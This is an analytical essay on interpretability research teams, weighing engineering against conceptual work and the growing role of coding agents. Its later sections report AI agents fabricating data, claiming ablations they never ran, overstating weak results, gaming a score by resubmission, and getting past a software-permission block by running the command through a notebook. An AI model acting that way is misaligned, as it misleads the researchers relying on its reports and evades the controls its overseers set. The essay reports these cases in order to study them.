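Nanda's path starts with small experiments, then develops research judgement, and leaves large systems until last, usually after someone has been hired. The practical case for this order is strong. Students can do publishable work with a rented GPU, and Nanda calls a paper a portable credential because it counts wherever its author wrote it. Research experience also helps engineers decide what to build, by helping them recognise when an idea has worked well enough to justify new infrastructure.

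The argument for learning systems engineering before research judgement is that a mentor can supply judgement more easily than code. A mentor can guide a pair of researchers in 90 minutes a week, but can't write their code in that time. Engineers can also earn a salary while they learn, and many more employers offer such jobs than do interpretability. Anthropic no longer requires its engineers to have research experience. The weakness of this plan is that someone else has to supply the judgement. Mentors like Nanda can take only a few people at a time, and an engineer who always relies on a colleague to choose the question will struggle to lead a project.

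Most people can't freely choose what to learn first, because working programmers have already learned systems and students seldom have access to large ones. Students make an avoidable mistake if they put off engineering until they apply for jobs, since Nanda's team rejects people for weak engineering. Contributing to an open-source project, as Zimmerman suggested, is free and would let them start in their first year.

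## Whether conceptual work is crowded out

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind often turns down promising researchers because their engineering isn't strong enough. Some of those people may be good at conceptual work, and teams that hire and reward people mainly for engineering could end up doing less of it.

### Defining the loss

Economists use "crowding out" for cases such as government borrowing that reduces private investment. In an interpretability team, conceptual work is crowded out if the growth of engineering causes the team to do less of it than it otherwise would. Outsiders can roughly estimate how much conceptual work a team does from what it publishes, but nobody can observe how much it would have done if its engineering hadn't grown and nothing else had changed.

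Suppose a team of ten has three people doing conceptual work. After hiring many engineers, it has 40 people, five of whom do conceptual work, so the conceptual share has fallen from 30% to 12.5%. If the team would have stayed at ten, with three conceptual researchers, without the engineers, the growth has added two. If the company would otherwise have spent some of the money on theorists and ended up with eight conceptual researchers, the growth has crowded out three. The share is 12.5% in both cases, so a falling share may only mean that conceptual work grew more slowly than engineering.

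A change of goals can also look like crowding out. Suppose a company gives its team a deadline for safety audits. The team hires engineers, two of its three theorists switch to auditing, and conceptual work declines. The deadline caused both the hiring and the decline, so those two theorists would still be auditing if the engineers left. This scenario is plausible. In June 2024, Anthropic said its interpretability team thought about its roadmap in terms of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to reaching safety milestones before developing or deploying more capable models. By 2026 it was citing audit deadlines in its job postings.

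### Four ways it could happen

Engineers could crowd out conceptual work by taking places on a team, but only if places are limited, some of the engineers' places would otherwise have gone to conceptual researchers, and the engineers do little conceptual work themselves. It is doubtful that places are limited, because Anthropic's team seems to have more than doubled after April 2024, and its engineering successes probably helped it get the extra places. The claim that engineers do little conceptual work is doubtful for the early team, where Tom Henighan and others did both kinds of work, but it is becoming more plausible as the company separates the jobs.

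The argument is stronger if senior people's time is what's scarce. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others, and that each of them could supervise only a few juniors well. The same people probably do much of the conceptual work, because producing good research ideas takes the longest to learn. Every engineer or junior researcher they supervise leaves them less time for that work. The number of juniors isn't about to shrink. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published material collected in April 2026, gives an estimate of 2,000–2,500 people finishing research fellowships in the wider field that year. Teams can protect senior researchers' time by hiring managers, as Anthropic does when it pairs a manager with a research lead, but good managers are scarce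 too.

Costly infrastructure could tie a team to one method. The premises are that the infrastructure serves only that method, that rival ideas lack similar support, and that the neglected conceptual questions tend to lead away from the method. For example, a researcher who suspects that features aren't straight directions can't easily test this at scale with a pipeline built to find straight directions, and weak first results may be due to the tools rather than the idea.

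Infrastructure built for one method can put new ideas at a disadvantage, because researchers have to test them with rough tools while the established method has excellent ones. Anthropic's policy of investing heavily in infrastructure only after an idea has had some success keeps the team from building for bad ideas, but it doesn't fully solve this problem. Much of the infrastructure isn't specific to one method, which is a better argument against the concern. Stored activations and access to a running model are as useful for probes and steering as for dictionaries.

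The team has also kept trying other approaches. In April 2024, while Anthropic was advertising superposition as an engineering challenge, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn announced a small working group on designing models that would be easier to interpret. In 2026 the team published a method that trains Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language, a very different approach from reading a dictionary of features. Google DeepMind is a more mixed case, since it released Gemma Scope 2 in the same year that it lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders. Its existing tools evidently made it easy to continue working on sparse autoencoders, but Nanda's team still moved to probes.

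Interviews that select for coding could keep conceptual researchers out. This argument assumes that every candidate has to program well, that programming skill is a poor guide to conceptual ability, and that a fair number of people are good at conceptual work but not at programming. For example, if ten of 100 applicants are excellent conceptual thinkers, one applicant in five passes the programming test, and the two skills are unrelated, the team can expect only two of the ten to pass.

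The evidence for the first two premises is good. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues report on 31 interviews with researchers, funders and heads of organisations, also for MATS. They found that nearly every role at the large AI companies requires very strong software skills, because people without them risk being overwhelmed by the company's code. A few interviewees thought that scores on a standardised programming test would also identify strong conceptual thinkers. Most thought that identifying them took extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks.

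The third premise is weaker, because yams and colleagues also found that most strong conceptual thinkers can design and run experiments. The timing is also a problem, because Anthropic's coding requirement for scientists may be older than its push for engineers. If so, the requirement would have kept conceptual work low all along, rather than making it fall as engineering grew.

Growth may introduce a different hiring filter. Several interviewees at growing organisations wanted research managers with vision and taste, but had noticed that people with these qualities tended to be less willing to compromise. They prioritised the ability to cooperate because they needed it. This filter fits the definition better than the coding test does, because growth leads organisations to hire such managers.

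Finally, measurable targets could draw effort away from questions that have none. This could happen if a team has a number that responds quickly, people who prefer work they can show is succeeding, and unmeasured questions that matter at least as much. A sparse autoencoder's loss is such a number. The April 2024 recipe for training autoencoders acknowledges that the work was "explicitly focused on lowering loss" and hadn't grappled with the fact that loss wasn't the ultimate objective. The researchers were generally excited by any change that consistently cut the loss by 1%.

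They also gave an example of a large change that the loss barely reflected. When they trained an autoencoder for twice as long with half as many features, both parts of the loss changed by less than 1%, but the number of features active on a typical input fell by 30%, which would have left a researcher with fewer features to read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the extreme case. Researchers could keep reducing the error by making dictionaries larger and sparser, but in the limit every activation would have its own feature, and the dictionary would only list what the model had computed without explaining it.

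The team knew about the problem, since the same month's updates included its attempts to redefine features and to test whether the model used them. In March 2024 it had also published an essay arguing that qualitative judgement may be more central to interpretability than to other fields. Having a target didn't stop the team from thinking about what the target left out, though nobody outside the team knows how it divided its time.

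### What theorists get from engineering

The main argument against crowding out is that engineering produces the phenomena theory has to explain. Some of Anthropic's conceptual work probably wouldn't exist without that engineering. In March 2025 the team published its attribution graphs, which rely on transcoders. By August it had published toy models of two problems that such graphs raise, "interference weights" and transcoders that give an unfaithful account of how a model works. In July Anthropic also published a note in which Olah restated the team's 2021 mathematical framework in terms of features, which the team could not yet extract when it wrote the original.

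In these cases the growth of engineering seems to have led to more conceptual work than there would otherwise have been, an effect economists call crowding in. A member of the interpretability team, commenting on the 2024 MATS report, wrote that *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. If so, whatever theorists have learned from that paper's features also depended on those engineers.

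In the same discussion, yams compared AI safety to physics just after relativity, when, in a remark attributed to Paul Dirac, second-rate physicists could do first-rate work. On this view, the field needs a lot of routine experimental work. But those physicists had a new theory to apply, whereas interpretability researchers have many findings and are still looking for a theory. Routine work may therefore give them more to explain without bringing an explanation closer. Engineers can produce findings faster than a few theorists can understand them, even if each new finding helps the theorists a little.

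### Counting the publications

The table sorts the 54 entries that Anthropic listed in the feed of its interpretability team's site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, from December 2021 to 6 July 2026. An entry counts as conceptual if its title or one-line description presents it as an essay or informal note about ideas, a toy model, or a mathematical framework. The *Circuits Updates*, which usually bundle several short notes, have their own column. All other entries, including new methods, tools, exercises and studies of Claude, go in the third column. The count leaves out the older articles in the journal Distill, which the site links to.

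| Year | Conceptual | Other separate entries | Circuits Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (December only) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2022 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2023 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 2026 (to 6 July) | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Six of the 14 separate entries up to the end of 2023 were conceptual, compared with three of the 21 since then. The number of conceptual entries per year also fell, from about three to just over one, while the team was growing quickly. Conceptual work therefore appears to have declined rather than just grown slowly.

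These numbers are small, however. If the nine conceptual entries were scattered at random among the 35 separate entries, six or more would fall in the earlier period about 7% of the time. Some of the classifications are also debatable. A March 2023 article that investigates why a real model contradicted the team's mathematical expectations could be called conceptual, and two of the 2025 entries link to the company's separate alignment site. Counting the article as conceptual and dropping those two entries would widen the gap slightly, to seven of 14 in the earlier period against three of 19 in the later one.

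The rule also leaves out essays inside the bundles. The April 2024 bundle included Henighan's piece on caloric, the abandoned theory of heat. The July 2024 bundle had notes on "five hurdles" and on linear representations, and the July 2025 bundle opened with Olah revisiting the 2021 framework. Counting just one piece from each of these bundles doubles the number since the start of 2024, from three to six. The yearly rate would still be lower than before 2024, and the two bundles from 2023 may contain similar notes. So some conceptual work evidently moved from long articles into short notes, which take less effort to write and are easier for outsiders to overlook.

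Conceptual work looks scarcer in the last year. After the toy model of 7 August 2025, the feed lists seven more separate entries and six bundles, and none of their descriptions mentions an essay, toy model or framework. But some of the seven contain plenty of conceptual material. One is about the geometry behind a counting task, which bears on whether single directions are the right units. Another uses a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. Counting by title puts these in the same category as a paper about a new tool.

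At most, the table can show a drop in the part of *A* that the team published under a recognisable label. The drop came as the team scaled up dictionary learning, which fits crowding out, but safety work was also becoming more urgent at the time, which fits a change of goals.

### What employers told MATS

MATS interviews from winter and spring 2024 provide evidence about demand. yams and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory and experiment and often start new lines of research. Iterators run many experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers have enough technical skill to be useful but excel at managing people and projects.

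Safety teams at the large AI companies wanted Iterators most, then Amplifiers. They had long backlogs of experiments to run and of questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Small organisations also wanted Iterators most, while those with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. Few showed much interest in Connectors, although most would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of important ideas. One interviewee said new ideas "would have to be really good", because many people offer ideas that aren't very good. Academics also wanted Iterators most, but valued Connectors more than the companies did.

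In the comments, yams said employers typically ask for 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors. Some Iterators do conceptual work, so these figures don't show that teams undervalue it. The report's examples of Iterators include Olah and Nanda, and Olah wrote or co-wrote much of the conceptual work in the publication count. The interviews suggest that employers value conceptual thinking in people who also run experiments, and have little use for beginners who offer only ideas.

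Asking existing organisations about their needs also biases the answer. One commenter compared it to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small laboratories form around one Connector's vision and have no vacancy for another, so someone with a different vision would have to found a new organisation. Funding for a new vision may also be hard to find. Funders of independent researchers told MATS that they would prefer more proposals within a few promising existing directions to many speculative new ones. That preference could hold back conceptual work across the field, though it would hinder an engineer with an unusual idea more than a theorist with a fashionable one.

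Neither round of interviews was specific to interpretability. MATS, which also trains and places researchers, kept the 2024 interviewees anonymous, so readers can't check how many came from interpretability teams. The Anthropic commenter objected that "Iterators" didn't describe that team's needs well, because it most needed managers and because research engineers mattered more than the report implied. yams replied that research engineers were a kind of Iterator.

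At the end of 2025, technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but a majority of those that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years because AI would take over more of the routine experiments. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, made a similar point in January 2026 when he discussed why demand for Iterators was starting to change, in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. When a reader commenting on the later report asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't formally assessed this. The expectation about Connectors is therefore a forecast from people whose earlier forecasts have not been formally assessed, though it does suggest that employers still care about new ideas.

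### Whether the foundations are sound

If conceptual work has fallen short, the field's basic concepts should be unclear, and many researchers say they are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, from January 2025, has almost 30 co-authors, including Lindsey and Joshua Batson from Anthropic and Nanda from Google DeepMind. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, compiled their views, and they may not all agree with every sentence. The review describes satisfactory formal definitions of a feature as elusive and leaves open whether superposition is a true account of networks or only a useful one. The word "feature" is also ambiguous, so some researchers now call a dictionary's entries "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever the model really uses.

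The linear representation hypothesis shows why definitions matter to engineers. It claims that a model combines concepts by adding their directions, and that it represents how strongly a concept is present by how far the activation goes in that concept's direction. The "Seine" activation in the earlier worked example fits both claims, since it is 2 times the river direction plus 4 times the French direction. An earlier version of the hypothesis added that every feature has only one dimension. The review describes that version as refuted, and credits Olah and Jermyn with clarifying the definition in 2024. A day of the week, for example, could be a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder can only use straight directions, so it would have to cut the circle into pieces, and a larger dictionary would produce more of them. Someone who counted live features would see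 progress, but the count might have little to do with how many things the model represents.

Atticus Geiger, another co-author of the review, made a harsher criticism in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. His own approach, causal abstraction, defines precisely what counts as an explanation. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be using and says where in the network each step takes place. The researcher then tests whether changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching place in the network.

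Geiger's example is a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two and then the third. For 1, 2 and 3, the running total after two numbers is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, the running total is 9. If we replace the 3 in the first calculation with the 9 from the second, the algorithm gives 12. We then make the same change in the network by copying the activation that supposedly holds the running total from the second run into the first. If the network also gives 12, and keeps matching the algorithm over many such pairs, the explanation passes the test. If it gives 6, that activation doesn't hold the running total.

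Geiger objected that sparse autoencoders learn only from activations that occur naturally and never from the effects of changing them, which he compared to doing science without experiments. If two concepts always appear together in the training text, for example, observation can't reveal which one the model uses to choose its answer, whereas changing one at a time could. An audience member argued that observation is enough because researchers can see every variable in a network. Geiger disagreed. In the example, seeing every variable doesn't help because the two concepts never occur separately.

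Geiger also wanted researchers to define success before they start and to hold themselves to that definition. He praised Redwood Research, a safety organisation, for doing this and concluding that interpretability was very hard. This complicates the worry about measurable targets, because in his view the field has too few clear criteria, and choosing a good one is itself conceptual work. A team that picks a loss because it is convenient may have skipped that work.

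There are good answers to his criticism, but none fully refutes it. Anthropic's researchers do run experiments by altering features and checking the output, but they do this after training the dictionary. Causal abstraction also needs someone to propose an algorithm first, and nobody has one for most of what a large model does. Geiger accepted that autoencoders might find features researchers hadn't thought of. When asked whether people should use his full formalism instead of informal checks, he replied that this is basically never necessary. The review adds that work based on theories of causation hasn't yet produced an agreed way to divide a network into components.

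The disagreement is mostly about how much confusion a field can tolerate. The review holds that confused concepts can still be useful, and cites Henighan's essay on caloric, which points out that the theory led to a correction of Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. Henighan expected the initial theories of interpretability to be wrong, and thought a central challenge would be to design experiments that showed it. He invited readers to think of an experiment that a 17th-century scientist could have used to disprove caloric, an exercise that had given him sympathy for the people who believed in it.

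The comparison is encouraging, but caloric was defined more precisely than features are. It was a substance that repelled itself and warmed whatever it entered, so people could predict that heat would flow from a hot object to a cold one, and they could eventually show that the theory was wrong. Superposition makes predictions in toy models, where researchers choose the true features themselves. In a real model, nobody has a definition that would settle whether a dictionary has found the right features, so researchers can always blame a failed experiment on the dictionary instead of the theory. Someone has to make the theory more definite before Henighan's plan of learning from its failures can work.

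Researchers were using "feature" loosely before anyone trained a large dictionary, so the growth of engineering did not start this confusion. But leaving it unresolved does more damage at scale, because a wrong assumption that once affected a small experiment can now affect petabytes of stored activations and months of staff time.

### Batson's open problems

In *Interpretability*, a talk dated 31 August and listed on a website of mathematics institutes, Batson (2026) compared untrained networks to physical systems and trained ones to living things. An untrained network's parameters are random numbers, so physicists' tools for large random systems can describe it. Training introduces peculiarities of the data and accidents of the order in which the network learned things, along with some robust structures. According to his abstract, Anthropic's team has found plenty of these "biological"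 or even "psychological" phenomena and traced some of them to specific parts of a model, but the field lacks a strong theory of which features of the data, the model and the training procedure produce them. He offered open problems suited to mathematics and toy models, and described the goal as moving from "artisanal" analysis towards a science.

Interpretability researchers can describe a circuit without knowing why training produced it, just as a biologist can describe an eye in great detail without knowing about evolution. This gap is separate from the missing definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* was a small theory of the kind Batson wants, because it tied overlapping directions inside the network to sparsity in the data.

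The talk could be read as a sign of neglect. The January 2025 review had already identified much the same gap, listing several mathematical theories of why networks generalise and finding that none had yet given interpretability researchers something they could easily use. Nineteen months later the gap remained, and Anthropic's team had in that time published two toy models and much other work. A senior researcher was also offering the problems to outsiders, which he might not need to do if enough of his colleagues were working on them.

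The talk also suggests that theory is wanted. Batson used it to pose problems that a mathematician can work on without a company's model or many GPUs, rather than to present results or recruit engineers. He could state the problems concretely because his team had spent years finding the phenomena. Small groups' work on toy models and arithmetic suggests that university researchers could make progress on such problems.

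The second reading has somewhat better support, because the theory is also missing where engineering never took over. University researchers have worked for years on why networks learn what they do, and the review lists their theories. These researchers weren't competing with infrastructure engineers for places on an interpretability team, and they still haven't found the theory Batson wants. The difficulty of the problem probably explains more of the gap than any team's hiring does.

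## Coding agents and the need for research engineers

Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected conceptual thinkers to become more valuable, because AI would take over more of the routine experiments. They had in mind coding agents, which write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. If agents can write research code easily, engineering should stop being scarce, and research should be limited by judgement about what to test.

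Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of the job's time that the sped-up part originally took, *s* is how many times faster that part has become, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole job. As an invented example, suppose an experiment takes ten days, with six for coding, two for deciding what to test and two for checking the results. If agents make the coding eight times faster, the experiment takes 4.75 days, which is about 2.1 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the experiment would still take four days. Adding engineers can therefore save at most three quarters of a day, compared with up to six days before agents.

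The argument fails if agents can't do the engineering that interpretability needs, if checking their work takes as much time as they save, or if they become as good at judgement as they are at code.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase that May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

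One of its examples resembles an infrastructure engineer's work. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. Running stable jobs on thousands of chips is hard to practise outside a large company, so it matters that an agent can already repair them, though this is one success chosen by the company that sells the agent.

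Anthropic also tested models' judgement on 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and from the best model of April 2026 in 64%.

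These moments were all chosen because the researcher had been wrong. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been a good one, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were bad (another invented share), the newer model would beat the researcher about 24% of the time. That makes it useful as a second opinion, but not good enough to replace the researcher. All of these figures come from the company itself, and none is reported separately for its interpretability team.

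### When there is a score

Agents do much better when someone has already defined a numerical score for the question. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would fix ten known faults in language models, such as deception and caving to a user's mistaken belief. Two of the three authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score, and posted the result for the others to build on.

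The score combined three to five safety tests:

$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{n}\frac{s_b-s_b^{0}}{1-s_b^{0}}\right)^{1/n}$$

For each test *b*, the fraction is the share of the gap that the method closed between the untrained model's result, $s_b^0$, and a perfect 1. Multiplying the fractions stops an agent from neglecting a test. A method that raises two tests from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves a third at 0.5 scores zero, while one that raises all three from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.2. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

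For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents never saw. To compare the agents with people, the researchers paid 28 safety researchers, each of whom had published on at least one of the faults, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The 30 ideas covered seven faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

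Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. The people were also unlucky with the scoring rule, because on three of the seven faults no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, which left the agents little to beat.

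In a second comparison, the researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so a person's sense of where to start seems to add little when a score exists. But people had chosen the faults and helped decide what counted as fixing them. Those choices mattered because methods that agents developed against a single test didn't carry over to others.

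The agents also narrowed the range of ideas. Of their methods for addressing models' tendency to cave to users, 98% used the same basic approach, which already dominated the literature. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Interpretability has few scores that researchers trust this much. An agent told to minimise reconstruction error would probably reduce it without finding better features. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such hard-to-supervise questions could look compelling while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and limit their claims to problems that public tests or automated audits can measure.

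### When there isn't

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that have no score to measure success. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, then asked original authors to review the results as they would conference submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate credit for GPUs.

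The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a clearer rewrite. Of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the agents might fail, nine expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement, so their report of the agents' success is more convincing than a similar claim from an AI company.

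The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One of the questions was close to ordinary interpretability work. The agent had to design a detector that warns when the data given to a model for tables differs from the model's training data. The signals it tried inside the model failed on small tests with artificial shifts in the data. Within 14 hours it had given up on all six of its approaches, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internals offered no advantage, although six failed signals are weak evidence that others would fail. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example.

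The other agent, which studied the personas that language models can adopt, planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started over. Each spent less than half of its model budget.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, the resulting paper had nearly all the same faults, although this agent found real data with a natural shift. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own preferred answers. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent couldn't report that it had failed instead. Even so, the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, which more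 engineers wouldn't have fixed.

### Agents on interpretability problems

Interpretability might seem well suited to coding agents. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Chenhao Tan calls it a "dream problem" for them because experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many claims by changing the model.

Goodfire has used agents in this way, and its *You and Your Research Agent* describes a task that one did well. The company gave its agent a model trained on DNA, a sparse autoencoder for that model, and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. The agent found one that is active on the stretches of DNA that code for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature. The task suited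 an agent because the tools were ready, there were many candidates to search, and biologists already know where those genes are. However, if the published finding was in the agent's training data, it may have guided the search.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found evidence of that problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent explained the parts of six circuits that people had already analysed, and it came close to the experts' explanations without consistently matching them. But the underlying model seemed to have memorised at least one of the published results, and it could guess others from superficial clues. An agent that designed its own experiments did about as well as a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once. Some of the human explanations were doubtful too. Researchers had labelled one component as attending to the previous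 word, but in a wider test it attended most to that word only 42% of the time.

Goodfire's failures are more worrying because they look like results. One kind of shortcut is for an agent that can't obtain a dataset to invent data showing the expected trend. Agents also accepted obviously flawed results, such as 100% accuracy, as breakthroughs. Others described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 combines how many of a detector's alarms are correct (precision, *P*) with how many real cases it catches (recall, *R*):

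$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If half of the examples are real cases, a detector that raises an alarm every time has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 0.67, which is above 0.5 even though it has learned nothing, so the score alone doesn't show that the agent had found a signal. A person who knew this would ask for the precision and recall, but only if they read the line of the report that gave the score.

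The company's examples involve GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may behave better. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by their main agents. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five. Tan's talk describes agents that claimed to have run ablations (experiments that remove part of the model) when their code showed they had not.

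Routine labelling of features has similar problems. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a LessWrong post, reports a manual check of 50 explanations from a standard automatic pipeline, which found that 38% were wrong, unreadable, too broad or too narrow. An agent that could test its guesses and steer the model only matched the pipeline's scores. Human experts scored worse than both, which suggests that the score doesn't measure something experts care about. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, propose having an agent test several competing explanations against each other, which at least makes it look for evidence against its first idea.

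There is less evidence about the largest engineering projects. The cases of Anthropic's crashing jobs and the broken GPU machines suggest that agents can help with pipelines, and Neuronpedia says a good prompt and a few dollars often produce a working interface. But no agent in these studies built anything like Goodfire's system for recording activations from a trillion-parameter model.

### Who checks the work

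Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents. Anthropic also found that human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. After comparing developers with their own earlier output and allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied their output by about 1.46. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

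Total pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

This didn't seem to harm the company. Developers undid changes no more often than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, these measures miss many kinds of defect, and they suit ordinary software better than research. Customers complain when a payment page breaks, but if a pipeline pools its samples of a feature's activations wrongly, as in the earlier example of the feature pages, the page looks normal and nobody reports the error.

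In the ten-day experiment from the start of this section, doubling the checking from two days to four would reduce the overall gain from 2.1 times to about 1.5. Goodfire reasonably replies that unreviewed experiments can sit in a folder without stopping other work, whereas unreviewed software gets in the way of everyone who has to build on it. That holds until somebody relies on one of the results, for example to decide what the team should scale up next.

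### What employers are asking for

Job postings don't yet suggest that employers are advertising for fewer research engineers, as they should be if agents had already replaced them. Anthropic advertised its new infrastructure job on the interpretability team in August, three months after the 80% figure. But postings don't show how many people a company hires, so hiring may still have fallen.

The work described in Anthropic's postings for engineers has shifted from designing experiments to running the systems that researchers use. We would expect this if agents were taking over the code for individual experiments, but a growing team with audit deadlines might have divided the work this way anyway.

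Agents may also create more engineering work. Goodfire saw agents try to install software, run into a permission block, and then get around it by running the same command through a notebook. Someone has to build an environment where that can't happen, which is close to one of the duties in the August job. People also attempt more when code is easier to produce. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and it wouldn't otherwise have been done.

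The interpretability job requirements compared earlier don't include skill with coding agents. A Google DeepMind posting does list it, but for a safety engineering job outside interpretability. The omission may mean little, because employers often reuse text from old postings and may take the skill for granted. Goodfire, for example, says that all of its researchers and engineers use AI tools daily.

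### Learning with agents

Agents are best at the skills that beginners learn fastest, which are writing, running and debugging experiments. Beginners can therefore finish more small projects, and they need the slower-to-learn skills of choosing and judging experiments sooner. Goodfire expects researchers at every level to take on duties like those of a professor running a laboratory, such as planning and supervising work and reviewing the results. MATS tests applicants to its empirical track on research taste and technical implementation.

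The danger is that beginners can't supervise work they have never done. An agent could do the steering-vector exercise described earlier in a few minutes, but it could also make one of the mistakes that produce no error message, and someone who has never done the exercise by hand probably wouldn't know to look for them. He and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the ability to evaluate AI output is concentrated among experienced developers, and that heavy reliance on AI can erode that ability.

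A sensible compromise is for learners to do each basic technique by hand once, then let agents do it while the learners predict the result before looking. This gives them practice in judging agents' work, which they will need if agents keep improving, and leaves them able to write the code themselves if agents stall. It takes a few weeks, which is worthwhile while teams still turn people down for weak engineering.

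### Engineers and theorists

If the trend holds, teams will probably need fewer people to write code for individual experiments, and a smaller group of systems engineers to keep the models, data and agents running safely. Theorists would also depend less on engineers. Someone who doubts that features are straight directions could have an agent build a rough pipeline for curved ones, without first persuading colleagues to spend months on it. New ideas would no longer have to compete with established tools for engineers' time, which is one way engineering could crowd out conceptual work.

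Theorists might then contribute most by defining what counts as success. In the study of alignment faults, agents could search for hours without guidance because people had already decided this. An agreed test of whether a dictionary has found the right features would let agents search the same way in interpretability. Without one, teams may drift towards work that agents can score, and agents that all favour the dominant approach in the literature would make this worse. Theorists also can't assume that agents will stay worse at judgement, since agents' suggestions are improving too.

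If agents improve only modestly, the software company's 1.46-fold gain may be a better guide. Ten engineers would then produce roughly what 15 did before, but the team would need the same skills. The extra work would still need review, which in research usually falls to the senior people who also supervise juniors and produce many of the ideas. Agents that write a lot of code but need constant checking could leave them less time for conceptual work.
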